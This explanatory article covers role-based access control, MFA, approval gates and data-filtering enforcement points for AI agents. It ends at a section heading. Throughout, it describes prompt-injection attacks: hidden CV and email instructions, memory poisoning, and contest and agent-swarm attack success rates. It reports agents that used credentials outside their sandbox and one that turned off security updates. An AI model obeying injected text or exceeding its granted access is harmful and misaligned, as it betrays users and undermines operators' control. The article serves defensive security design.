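# Role-based access control, multifactor authentication and human approval in the management of AI agents

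## AI agents, the interfaces that manage them, and the three safeguards

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Unlike a chatbot that only returns text, an agent can search a mailbox, change a customer record or start a payment, often with nobody watching. Companies and public bodies run agents on their own data, and someone has to set them up, decide what they can access and stop them when they go wrong. Ordinary computer security offers three safeguards: roles that limit what each agent can reach, multifactor authentication (MFA) for the people who administer agents, and human approval before an agent's configuration changes. All three predate language models, and agents make them harder to rely on, mostly because an agent may act on text written by a stranger.

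### The parts of an agent

An agent that handles supplier invoices, for example, is built around a language model, which on its own can only take in and produce text. An ordinary program gives the model written instructions (match each invoice to an order, flag any mismatch) and a list of tools, such as a search over the order database and a function that schedules a payment. When an email arrives, the program adds its text to the model's input. The model replies with a request to use one of the tools, the program runs the tool and returns the result, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer.

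The mailbox and the order database are the agent's data sources. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes that the program feeds back to the model in later sessions. Because the database and the payment system accept only known callers, the agent holds credentials, secret keys or tokens that it presents with its requests. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies warn in their guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that each of these parts gives an attacker another way in.

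The model's requests reach the payment system only through other software, which can refuse them. The enforcement point is the component outside the model that allows or refuses a request. A £10,000 payment limit set there holds whatever the model produces, whereas the model may not follow the same limit written in its instructions.

A clerk who asks an agent to chase a late invoice is using it, while a colleague who adds a payment tool, rewrites the instructions or switches off the logging is managing it. A management interface is any console, programming interface or file through which people or programs create agents, configure them, give them permissions or stop them. A configuration change is a change to an agent's instructions, model, tools, permissions, credentials, memory, logging or approval rules. Someone who controls the management interface can decide what every agent behind it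 does, whereas someone who misuses a single agent is limited to what that agent can do.

An agent's memory blurs the line between using the agent and configuring it. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a demonstration by the security company Forcepoint in which a travel assistant read a web page containing hidden text, stored that text as a trusted fact and later recommended the attacker's fake booking provider. The hidden text changed the agent's configuration without anyone opening a management interface.

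### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication confirms that you are who you claim to be, as when a clerk at a parcel counter checks your passport. The clerk then checks your authorisation to collect the parcel, which requires that it is addressed to you or that the addressee has signed a note letting you collect it. This second check is needed because a genuine passport does not entitle you to your neighbour's parcel.

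Computer systems separate the two questions in the same way. A principal is anyone or anything that a system can identify and grant permissions to, such as a person, an agent or another service. The principal first proves its identity, and the system then looks up what that principal may do. The Directorate and its partners want developers to make each agent a separate principal with its own keys, instead of letting several agents share a principal. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues similarly want access systems to distinguish agents from humans, so that an organisation can trace an action to the agent that took it and the person it was acting for.

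Authentication checks only the proof of identity presented. A thief who copies an agent's key therefore passes as the agent, and the logs will attribute the thief's actions to the agent.

### What each safeguard does

A permission is the right to perform one operation on one kind of object, such as reading invoices. A role is a named set of permissions, and under role-based access control (RBAC) principals hold permissions only through their roles. An administrator might assign the invoice agent a role that lets it read invoices and orders and draft payments, but not release them. If the model then generates a request to release a payment, the enforcement point blocks it, whatever prompted the request. Roles should follow the principle of least privilege, which gives a principal only the permissions its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the counter-example of a calendar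 bot that can access everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The necessary permissions are fairly easy to list for a payroll program that does the same thing every month. They may be harder to list for an agent, and Booth and colleagues leave open how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment.

Multifactor authentication (MFA) requires at least two different kinds of proof to log in, such as a password and a hardware key. A criminal who tricks an administrator into typing a password into a fake page still can't log in without the key, although some other kinds of second factor can be stolen through a fake page too. An agent running unattended can't press a button on a hardware key, so ordinary MFA protects the accounts of the people who manage agents, while the agents' own credentials need other safeguards.

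An approval gate is a technical block that holds a change until an authorised person approves it. Suppose an administrator wants to let the invoice agent release payments. The gate holds the request until a second person has read and approved it, and only then does the new permission take effect. Approval gates are usually combined with separation of duties, a rule that no single principal may carry out every step of a sensitive operation. Without that rule, the administrator could approve the request alone. Approving a configuration change differs from approving an action, such as a single payment, and an organisation can require either without the other. In both cases the software has to enforce the wait. If the model decides when to ask a human, anyone who can steer the model can make it skip the request. This is a good reason for the Directorate's advice that designers or operators decide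 when approval is needed and never delegate that decision to the agent.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a sentence in their CV instructing the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. The potential harm is greater with an agent. The 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a model developed by Anthropic, describes an email containing hidden instructions to send the last month of internal messages. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the email and sends the messages, and the attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

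Language models have this weakness because they receive instructions, emails and tool results as one sequence of tokens (fragments of text) and predict the next token from all of them. Databases once had a comparable weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers fixed it by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database could never run the text. A language model has no such separation, but developers can train it to give priority to its operator's instructions, or mark outside text as data. These measures make the model less likely to follow the wrong text but do not rule it out, and David C thinks it quite possible that there will never be a complete fix.

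*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's final reply also gave the user no hint of what had happened. The contestants had an easier task than real attackers because they could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which tool call to aim for. The models tested are also no longer new.

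Newer models do much better on some tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against the model in 129 browser scenarios. Opus 5 looks weaker against a persistent attacker in results that Anthropic published later. The security company Gray Swan trained an attacking program on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, and then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against Opus 5. With the model's extended reasoning switched on, only 2.68% of attempts worked, but at least one worked in 27 of the 40 scenarios. Detectors that screen incoming text for injected instructions cut that to 11. These figures are on the high side, because few real attackers can practice on the exact scenario and then try 200 times unnoticed, but they show that the browser result does not mean prompt injection is solved.

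In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested seven models against 16 attacking agents that shared notes and made up to 320 attempts on each of 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model, withstood the attacks in 66 scenarios, and none of the other six did so in more than 10. The researchers had switched off the Gemini models' external defences, and the attackers' goals were harmless tool calls, which a model may be less likely to refuse than an obvious theft. In a smaller trial with Google's defences on, a version of the attack succeeded against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, using at most 25 queries per scenario. Stronger attacking models also did better against nearly every target, so a defence that works this year may fail against next year's attackers.

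An organisation therefore has to plan for an agent that an outsider may steer, even when nobody has stolen its credentials. The steered agent logs in with its own valid key and uses permissions that an administrator deliberately gave it. Security engineers call a highly privileged program a confused deputy when someone without its permissions gets it to use them on their behalf. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call. A principal's blast radius is everything an attacker can read, change or trigger after taking it over, and an agent's can be large from the first day.

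### Four threats

An outsider may reach the management interface because someone left a console open to the internet without a login or because a software flaw lets visitors skip the login. Authentication is the missing safeguard here, and MFA strengthens it only if every route in requires a login. A second factor on the console doesn't protect an unguarded programming interface behind it. The agents' roles offer little protection, since administrators edit them in the management interface. An approval gate can still work if it runs on a separate system, but it adds little protection if the intruder can switch off the approval rule from the same console.

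MFA exists to stop thieves from using an administrator's stolen login. If a thief gets past it, for instance by taking over a session after the administrator has logged in, the administrator's role limits what the thief can do. If that role only allows editing the invoice agent's instructions, the thief cannot give the agent new tools. An approval gate with a second approver stops changes that the role would allow, but the thief can still read whatever the console displays. A thief who steals an agent's key can bypass the administrator's login and the approval gate and go straight to the database, where only the agent's role limits the thief's access.

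MFA does not help when an attacker steers an agent through its input, because nobody is impersonating an administrator. Human approval of configuration changes helps only if the injected text leads the agent to alter its own settings or another agent's. Role-based access control offers the most protection of the three. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in its workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the audit log looks normal. Narrower roles would have blocked much of that, but they would not block harm done with permissions the agent needs for its job. In one scenario that Dziemian and colleagues used, the injected text led an email assistant to leave a message about a contract deadline out of the summary and mark it as read, which an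 assistant that sorts mail must be able to do.

The remaining threat is harm that an employee or agent causes without any attacker. For example, an employee might delete the wrong permission rule, or an agent told to keep a server running might turn off security updates because they cause restarts. Agents sometimes exceed their limits to finish a task. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, and the earlier Mythos 5 in 39%, in a deliberately weakened test environment where most tasks had no other solution. MFA does not prevent honest mistakes, because the person logging in really is the employee. Roles limit what a mistake can break, and an agent without permission to edit permissions cannot widen its own. The approval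 gate addresses this threat most directly, because a second person must approve a change before it takes effect, but it depends on that person reading the change and understanding what it will do.

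## How roles define what an agent may do

A role still limits what an agent can do after an attacker has manipulated it, but the limits are only as strict as the permissions in the role. The standard model for defining roles predates language models, and most of it applies to agents unchanged. The exceptions are rules that depend on each login belonging to a different person.

### The standard model

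NIST traces role-based access control to a 1992 paper by David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn, in which users could reach a system's data only through roles. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) expanded this into a family of models, from a minimal one to a full version with hierarchies and constraints. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) combined the competing versions and became the basis of the 2004 US standard.

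The model has three sets: principals (U, for users), roles (R) and permissions (P). Administrators connect them with two lists of pairs. The user assignment, UA ⊆ U × R, records which principal holds which role. The permission assignment, PA ⊆ P × R, records which permission belongs to which role. A principal can hold several roles, and several roles can contain the same permission. No list links principals directly to permissions, so anyone asking why an agent can read an invoice only has to look at its roles. Sandhu and colleagues treated users as people for simplicity, but noted that the concept could cover "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots".

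A principal works in sessions, and in each session it can activate some of its roles and leave the others off. If user(s) is the principal behind session s, its active roles must come from the user assignment:

roles(s) ⊆ {r | (user(s), r) ∈ UA}

The session then has every permission that belongs to at least one active role:

permissions(s) = ⋃ {p | (p, r) ∈ PA}, taken over every r in roles(s)

An agent's request passes only if at least one of its active roles grants the permission it needs. Activating another role can add permissions but never remove any, so an administrator can't use one role to restrict what another allows.

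### Three agents at one firm

Suppose a firm has 100,000 customer records, 5,000 invoices and 30 software tools, and runs a support agent, a finance agent and a deployment agent, which installs new versions of the firm's software. With purely illustrative numbers, the role table could look like this:

| Role | Who holds it | Records it can read | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Support agent | 100,000 customer records | 6, including customer search and drafting a reply |
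| Finance | Finance agent | 5,000 invoices | 5, including drafting a payment |
| Payment release | Finance manager (a person) | 5,000 invoices | 1, which releases a payment |
| Deployment | Deployment agent | None | 4, including installing software on a test server |
| Production release | Deployment agent, normally inactive | None | 1, which installs software on the live servers |

No tool appears in two roles, so the three agents can use 16 of the 30 tools between them. None of them can use the other 14, which include the tool that releases payments. If the agents shared one principal with full access, an attacker who steered any one of them could reach all 105,000 records and all 30 tools.

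Suppose customer 512 sends a support ticket with hidden text, and the text leads the support agent to request invoice 3,107. The enforcement point looks up the session's active roles and finds only Support. That role doesn't include permission to read invoices, so the enforcement point refuses the request.

If the hidden text instead contains a request for the home address of customer 48,212, the system allows it, because the Support role includes permission to read customer records. The role let the agent read 100,000 records, although it needed only one to answer the ticket.

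### Hierarchies and separation of duties

Many roles share permissions, and a role hierarchy saves administrators from listing them repeatedly. A senior role inherits all the permissions of the roles below it. In an example from Sandhu and colleagues, a physician role inherits all the permissions of the health-care provider role and can have others of its own. The firm could create a support supervisor role that inherits Support and adds refunds. The drawback is that any permission added to Support also reaches every role above it.

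Ferraiolo and colleagues express separation of duties as a constraint on roles, written as a pair (rs, n), where rs is a set of roles and n is at least 2. Under static separation of duties, no principal may hold n or more of the roles in rs. The firm would write ({Finance, Payment release}, 2), and the system would refuse to give both roles to the same principal. A larger n allows looser rules. For example, an organisation might split purchasing into four roles and let no principal hold three of them. The check has to count inherited roles too, or an administrator could bypass it by creating a senior role that inherits both Finance and Payment release.

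Dynamic separation of duties applies the same kind of pair to the roles active in a session. In Ferraiolo and colleagues' example, a shop employee has both the cashier and cashier supervisor roles, and supervisors sign off corrections to a cashier's open drawer. The employee has to drop the cashier role, which means closing the drawer, before acting as a supervisor.

Neither constraint controls the order of steps. Sandhu and colleagues say that their model doesn't cover sequences of operations, such as the steps a purchase request must go through before it becomes an order, and that other controls must be added to do this. This is a bigger gap for agents than for payroll programs, because an agent may choose a different sequence of steps each time.

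### When the principal is an agent

Sandhu and colleagues warn that separation of duties fails if one person has two user names, since the system treats them as two principals and lets each hold one of the conflicting roles. Agents make this easy to do by accident. An employee who runs one agent with the Finance role and another with the Payment release role controls both steps, although each agent obeys the constraint. The system can detect this only if it records who is responsible for each agent.

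That is one practical reason why Microsoft advised in July 2026 that every agent should have its own identity, a written purpose and a named human owner. Revoking one agent's access is also slow when agents share a secret key.

Two agents may be a poor substitute for two people, even if the agents have different owners. Ferraiolo and colleagues explain that separation of duties makes fraud require collusion, and that organisations make collusion less likely by choosing people with different skills or divergent interests. If both agents use the same language model and read the same invoice, one instruction hidden in it could steer them both. The firm avoids this problem by assigning the release of payments to a human finance manager in its role table.

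Dynamic separation of duties, which stops a user from activating two conflicting roles at once, may not be enough to separate an agent's roles. When an agent drops one role and activates another, its input may still contain everything it read in the first role, including injected instructions. To prevent this, the firm would have to start the second role in a new session and carry nothing over.

Microsoft recommends designing roles around small tasks, such as creating a draft ticket, rather than around teams or organisation charts, and keeping separate roles for reading and writing. Otherwise, it warns, a team may give an agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick and the job only seems to involve reading. When the team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, it grants more access than it meant to and never redesigns the role. Microsoft also warns that an agent that can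 open emails, files, support tickets and source code may seem low-risk in each system separately, yet it can connect data across all four. A review that checks roles one at a time will miss the combined risk.

Permissions can also be temporary. Microsoft suggests keeping an agent's identity stable and its everyday role minimal, then activating a stronger role only while a particular job needs it. In the example, the deployment agent normally runs with only the Deployment role active. If hidden text in a code comment leads it to request an installation on the live servers, the enforcement point refuses because the agent's Production release role isn't active. This protection fails if the agent can activate the role itself, since the hidden text could lead it to do that first. A person or a separate program has to decide when to activate the role, and the activation has to expire automatically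 because, Microsoft notes, temporary access without an expiry time becomes permanent in practice.

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* similarly recommends that credentials last 15 to 60 minutes, so that a stolen one soon expires. Short lifetimes protect much less against an attacker who manipulates the agent itself, because the agent receives a new credential for its next task.

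AWS also recommends a permission ceiling for every agent. Administrators write the ceiling separately from the agent's policy, the document that lists its permissions, and the agent can use only permissions that appear in both. Suppose the ceiling for the support agent covers customer records and tickets. If an intruder, a careless colleague or the agent itself adds "read invoices" to the policy, the agent still can't read invoices. An account that can edit both the policy and the ceiling could remove this protection, so the firm should not let the same account change both. The ceiling blocks only permissions outside it, so the agent can still access the 99,999 customer records that have nothing to do with a given ticket.

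### Why roles are coarse

A role can only be as narrow as the permissions the software offers. *AC4A* (2026), which proposes an access control framework for agents, gives the example of someone who wants an agent to create one calendar event. The person has to grant access to the whole calendar interface, and the agent may then be able to read and change existing events. Sample roles in product documentation can be broad too. In WSO2's *Access control for agents*, which covers an identity management product, the role for a customer support agent may include access to customer databases, knowledge bases and ticket systems.

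Finer permissions help, but the number of roles then grows quickly. Suppose the firm wants to confine each agent to one of 12 sales regions and one of four sensitivity levels. It needs a separate role for each combination of function, region and level, such as "Support, North, low sensitivity". With three functions, that makes 3 × 12 × 4 = 144 roles. Activating separate "North" and "low sensitivity" roles alongside Support would not confine the agent, because active roles combine their permissions and the agent would still have all the customer records from Support. To confine the support agent to the customer in the current ticket, the firm would need 100,000 roles, one per customer, and would have to activate the right one each time a ticket arrived.

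Security engineers call this role explosion. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) avoids it by checking each request against rules about properties of the requester, the object and the situation. NIST's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations* treats a role as one such property, which makes RBAC in some ways a special case of ABAC. The firm could keep its original roles and replace the 144 combinations with two rules: the record's region must match the agent's, and its sensitivity must not exceed the agent's level. A third rule would require the customer number on the record to match the one on the ticket. The request for customer 48,212 would fail because the ticket came from customer 512.

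These rules depend on accurate labels, because a mislabelled record gets the wrong protection. The ticket's customer number also has to come from a source the attacker can't write to. If the enforcement point took the number from the model's own request, hidden text could change it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, makes the same distinction in general terms. A retrieved document may supply facts, and a trusted directory may supply evidence of who the authorised recipient is, but neither can approve a disclosure just because the agent has read it.

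ABAC also makes it harder to find out who can do what. With the role table, an auditor can see who can read invoices by checking one column. With rules, the auditor may have to run a large set of them in exactly the order that the system does, and it can be impossible to work out the risk attached to a particular job (Kuhn, Coyne and Weil, 2010, *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control*). But according to NIST's guide, an organisation that has to use roles to enforce a policy, such as requiring recent privacy training before anyone opens a medical record, will find it difficult and costly to demonstrate that it complies. So rules make it easier to show that the system follows a written policy, while roles make it easy to list what one principal can reach. For agents, that list is probably more useful, because it also shows what an attacker could reach by taking over the agent.

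Kuhn and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps the list. Roles set an agent's maximum permissions, and attribute rules can only reduce them, so a request passes if an active role holds the permission and the rules allow it. They suggest using roles for properties that rarely change, such as a job, and rules for those that change often, such as the time of day. Ten yes-or-no properties could require up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 roles, or as many rules. If four are stable and six change often, the maximum falls to 16 roles and 64 rules. In the firm's case, the auditor could still see from the table that the support agent has no access to invoices, and the rule about tickets would reduce the agent's access from 100,000 customer records to one at a time.

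Software for agents has started to include attribute rules. WSO2's rules can stop an agent from logging in to an application outside business hours, for example, but the company lists fine-grained control inside applications as a future feature. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents an attribute-based system that runs on a separate server and inspects an agent's tool use for risks, both within one tool and across several.

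### What the proposals for agents have measured

Two papers from 2025 propose roles for controlling AI agents but assign them to different principals. *Securing AI Agents* (Ganie, 2025) assigns them to the people who use agents on MYWAI, an industrial platform. An Admin manages the system, a User builds and runs agents, and a Client mostly views results. The software checks the person's role before passing a request to the agent, which has no role of its own.

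Ganie simulated 200 sessions, 50 of which contained unauthorised requests, such as a Client trying to reconfigure an agent. The role check alone blocked 44 of the 50, and adding a second login factor raised that to 49. In a separate test of 30 prompt injections, 22 succeeded without access control, 6 with roles alone, and 1 with roles and a second factor. Average response time was 32 milliseconds without access control, 41 with roles alone, and 55 with both.

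The delays are plausible, but the security results are puzzling. An enforcement point that checks every request against a correct role table should block all 50 unauthorised requests, and Ganie doesn't explain why six got through. It is also unclear why a second factor would make injections fail, since it doesn't change the text that the model reads. The attacks were typed queries telling the agent to ignore its instructions. They didn't include text hidden in a document, which would arrive during the session of a legitimate user whose role allows the request.

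*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025), a design guide with sample code and not an experiment, gives roles to the agents themselves. In its design, one model writes a complete plan before the agent reads any outside data. Each step gets only the tools it needs, so an agent that is adding up costs can't send email. The agent's role limits which tools any step can be given. An agent with the role DataReader can't write data or send messages, even if the plan mistakenly includes such a step. According to the paper, agent frameworks such as CrewAI did not yet offer roles of this kind.

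In their design, though, the planning model chooses each agent's role. Anyone who can steer the planner, such as a malicious user who writes the original request, might get it to choose a role with more permissions. The standard RBAC model avoids this because administrators assign roles to users, and a session can activate only the roles assigned to its user.

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) tests a product that works more like the standard model. The researchers work for Skilder, which makes the product. The agent starts with a list of roles and unlocks tools by loading the roles it needs. It can load only roles from a set that is fixed when the session starts. The researchers ran six models through 13 tasks with a simulated version of the enforcement point, which executed no forbidden calls.

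In one task, a user asked for ordinary support and then pressed the agent to delete accounts, claiming that a manager had approved it. Agents with every tool available behaved safely in 58.3% of 60 runs. Agents whose session allowed only the support role behaved safely in all 60, as did a group of specialist agents once the researchers had removed its administrator agent. The safety therefore came from making the deletion tool unavailable, which any role system can do. If the session had allowed the administrator role, the agent could have loaded it. The tests also included a $500 limit on refunds, which depends on a property of the request and so is closer to attribute-based access control (ABAC) than to a plain role.

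With this design, two of the smaller models, from the Qwen and Ministral families, often failed to load the role they needed and so didn't finish the task.

### Listing permissions in advance

Defining a role assumes that somebody can write down in advance what an agent needs. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent's plan is often incomplete when it receives its permissions, because it may discover a new resource or switch tools after seeing intermediate results. They describe an assistant preparing a report from approved records, which it could process locally or send to an outside service. Both routes produce the report, but the second discloses the records to another organisation, and people may not know at the outset which route the agent will take.

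The objection holds for exact lists, since the firm can't predict every tool the support agent will need next month. It is weaker against upper bounds, because the firm can safely say that the agent will never need to install software on the live servers. Limits like this are enough to write the role table, and the hard part is narrowing the roles.

AWS suggests deriving permissions from logged use. An analysis tool reads the log of the agent's actions and generates a policy that allows only those actions. AWS also suggests repeating the review every quarter to remove permissions that the agent no longer uses. This works well for access to tools. If the finance agent has used only four of its five tools in three months, the fifth is a good candidate for removal.

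Deriving permissions from logs works less well for data. If a support agent answers tickets from 3,000 customers in a month, the log shows that it reads customer records, and the obvious policy to derive is permission to read customer records, which it already had. Logs also record what an agent did, not what it needed to do, so the new policy can end up permitting a wasteful habit or an undetected attack. Rare jobs are another problem. If an agent prepares a tax filing once a year, a three-month log may not include it, and the enforcement point will then refuse the agent's request. Somebody has to decide whether to grant the permission, and AWS warns against granting it without checking that the request was legitimate, because permissions that teams add in response to errors are rarely removed.

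Other researchers derive permissions from the task instead of the agent's past activity. Zhou and Zhang's survey describes MiniScope, which selects permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan, and Conseca, which generates a policy from context that designers have marked as trusted. A plan-based method can handle a job that the agent has never done. But if an attacker has influenced the plan, the permissions will cover the steps the attacker wants. Conseca limits this risk by using only trusted context. Progent, another system in the survey, requires approval before a policy expands.

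Tests of such methods don't always use real work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) used a dataset that a language model generated and independent experts relabelled as a check. Synthetic tasks can show whether a method picks sensible permissions for a clearly described job, but they are a weaker guide to how it handles the vague and changing requests that make permissions hard to list.

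## Where limits on an agent's data are enforced

A role table protects data only when software checks requests against it and refuses those it doesn't allow. An agent's request for data usually passes several places where this can happen. For example, the support agent may be working on a ticket from customer 512 when hidden text in the ticket leads the model to look for the home address of customer 48,212. The request can fail at the list of tools, the check on the tool call, the database, the document search or the edge of the network. Each of these enforcement points works with different information, so each can miss different violations.

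### The tool list

At the start of a session, the program around the model looks up the active roles and sends the model a description of each tool those roles allow. The support agent gets six tools, none of which can release payments. A model without a description of the payment tool is unlikely to generate a call to it.

Leaving a tool off the list doesn't block it, though. A model can generate the name of any tool, including one mentioned in an email, and a program that doesn't check will run whatever tool the model names. The program has to check every call against the list before running it. Very general tools are another weakness, because a tool that runs arbitrary commands or database queries may be able to do the work of many of the 24 tools the firm left out.

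For customer 48,212 the list is no obstacle, because the agent needs customer search to answer any ticket at all.

### The check on each call

The model now generates a call to customer search with the number 48,212. The enforcement point receives the tool's name, its arguments, the identity of the session and the customer number from the ticket system. It rejects the call under the firm's attribute rule because the two numbers don't match.

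If the model searches by surname and street instead, the arguments no longer contain a customer number. Because the check depends on correctly translating arguments into the data they refer to, the enforcement point must either work out which records the search would return or refuse all searches of this kind.

*AC4A* puts the translation into code. Each application arranges its data as a tree, such as year, month and day, and a permission for one branch covers everything below it. When the agent makes a call, a function written by the application's developer takes the actual arguments and returns the permissions that the call needs. A request for calendar events from 1 to 31 January 2024, for example, needs permission to read January 2024. The framework then subtracts everything that the agent's existing permissions cover, and the call passes only if nothing is left:

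needed ∖ (granted₁ ∪ granted₂ ∪ …) = ∅

It repeats this for each type of action, so permission to read never satisfies a need to write.

The paper demonstrates the framework on a tic-tac-toe game and on a flight booking using Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read calendar entries for June 2026 could not read July or add an event on 29 June. It could search for flights, but it needed a new permission to book one and another to read the credit card. The same permissions worked for an agent that used a web browser, because the framework covered the forbidden parts of each page before the agent received it.

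The paper demonstrates the framework on chosen requests and doesn't measure delays or error rates. The protection also depends on the developer's function correctly reporting what data each call needs. If the function reports only January for a call that also reads half of February, the extra data goes through. On web pages, anything the configuration file doesn't mention stays visible. Permissions last until someone removes them, and the framework can't yet express a limit such as "purchases under $200".

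Checking calls one at a time also misses harmful combinations. The support agent is allowed to read customer records and send email, but the firm doesn't want it to email a customer's record to a stranger. AgentGuard, the attribute-based system from Luo and colleagues, covers such sequences. A small client program intercepts each tool call and forwards it to a central server, whose rules can use the agent's identity, the tool, its arguments, the destination address and the session history. One rule could refuse all outside email once the agent has read a customer record in that session. The server can also pass a doubtful call to a language model or a person.

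Luo and colleagues say that adding the client takes about ten lines of code, but they report no test cases, detection rates or delays. The agent's side supplies the role and trust level that the rules rely on, and it also carries out the server's decision, so an attacker who controlled the agent's machine could falsify the role or ignore the decision. The project lists protection for groups of cooperating agents as future work.

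Some leaks can't be detected from the history of a single session, even if it is complete. For example, an agent might send tickets from customers in debt to one queue and all other tickets to another. Every step is permitted, yet anyone who can see the queues learns who is in debt. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) tested nine language models as judges of individual actions, using leaks that appear only when two runs are compared. Eight models blocked nothing in 30 trials, and Kimi K2.6 stepped in 3 times. When the researchers showed the models both runs, eight of the nine caught the leak in all 30 trials.

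### The row-level rule

If the search by surname gets past the call check, it reaches the database. Administrators can attach a row-level rule to a table, which is a condition the database adds to every query. The firm's rule could require the customer number in the row to match the one on the session's ticket. The database then returns only rows that meet both the query and the rule. In a session for customer 512, a search for customer 48,212's surname returns no rows unless the two customers share that surname, in which case it returns only customer 512's.

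The row-level rule applies to every tool that reads the table through the agent's account, including tools the firm adds later. Here too, the ticket number has to come from trusted software, not the agent's own queries. Administrative accounts often bypass row-level rules, and the rule doesn't apply to copies of the data, such as a spreadsheet exported from the table. Because the rule selects only rows, the firm needs a separate restriction on columns if the agent should see customer 512's orders but not their bank details.

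Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had no row-level rules in early 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* reports that researchers at the security company Wiz found a database key in the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. Such a key is safe to publish when row-level rules are in place, because it then only identifies the project, but without them Moltbook's key let anyone read and change the entire production database.

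Moltbook's database held 1.5 million access tokens, 30,000 email addresses and a few thousand private messages between agents. An outsider could have used the tokens to post as any agent on the site. Write access was arguably worse, because an outsider could have injected instructions into posts that agents would read. Narrow roles for the agents would not have helped, because a visitor with the key could reach the database without going through an agent. Moltbook has since fixed the flaw.

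### Filtering documents in retrieval

The address of customer 48,212 may also appear in a complaint letter in the firm's document store, where the rule on the customer table doesn't apply.

Agents commonly search documents by retrieval. First, a program splits every document into passages, uses a model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, and stores the lists in an index. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When the agent searches, the program converts the query in the same way, finds the passages with the closest lists and adds their text to the model's input. The filter can remove forbidden passages before or after the search, but it has to do so before the program adds their text to the input.

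Filtering after the search is simpler but can leave too few results. Suppose the index returns the 20 closest passages, and the program discards those the session isn't allowed to read. If the session is allowed to read 5% of all passages, and permission is unrelated to relevance, one passage remains on average (20 × 0.05). The chance that none remains is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The program would have to fetch about 400 passages to end up with 20. For an agent restricted to the data of one customer out of 100,000, most searches could return nothing even when useful documents exist.

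Filtering results after the search can also leak data, because the forbidden passages have already left the index and a log or re-sorting program may store them before the filter runs. Even a message such as "3 results hidden" would confirm that customer 48,212 had complained about something.

Filtering before the search avoids most of this, because the index searches only permitted passages and returns the 20 closest. However, the search becomes slower or less accurate, because many fast indexes follow links between neighbouring passages, and a strict filter rules out most of the neighbours.

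Filtering first requires the index to hold a copy of each document's permissions, which becomes outdated when those permissions change. If a manager restricts the complaint letter at 10:00 and the index updates at midnight, the agent can still retrieve the letter for 14 hours. The delay is less serious when someone shares a document with the agent, because the document is only missing from its results until the update. Storing the names of groups in the index instead of individual people reduces the problem. The program can then look up a group's members during each search, so someone who changes jobs loses access immediately. Changes to a document's own permissions still don't take effect until the index updates.

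A sensible design combines the two filters. The index first narrows the search using its copied permissions. The program then checks the 20 remaining passages against the current permissions in the original document system, before the model receives any of their text. Twenty live checks per search are practical, and they catch permissions withdrawn since the last update.

### Summaries and memory

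An agent also writes new text, which starts out with no permissions of its own. If it summarises a contract and a personnel file, anyone who can open the summary may learn what is in the file. The cautious rule is that only people who may read every source may read the summary:

readers(summary) = readers(source₁) ∩ readers(source₂) ∩ …

If an agent summarizes a contract that legal staff and managers may read and a personnel file that personnel staff and managers may read, only managers may read the summary. This rule has to cover every document in the model's input, because nobody can reliably tell which ones influenced a given sentence. With a few dozen sources, there may be nobody who is allowed to read them all, and someone with the authority to release the text then has to decide whether to do so.

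Zhou and Zhang describe systems that automate part of this. Fides labels data for confidentiality and trustworthiness and tracks the labels as the agent works. CaMeL separates planning from data processing and records which values depend on which others, so it can check a tool call against the restrictions on all the data that went into it. Both rely on correct initial labels and sound rules for when data may be released.

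Memory spreads data in the same way, but later. On Monday the support agent helps customer 48,212 and saves a note with their new address. On Tuesday it opens customer 512's ticket, and the program loads the note along with the rest of the memory. The agent now has the address without querying the database for it, so the row-level rule can't block it. The firm needs either a separate memory for each customer or labels on the notes and a filter like the one for documents.

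Checking only an agent's final answers would miss many leaks of private data. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026), which tests nine models in simulated business systems, therefore also counts private data that an agent puts into tool arguments, ticket descriptions, internal notes or summaries for a colleague.

### The network

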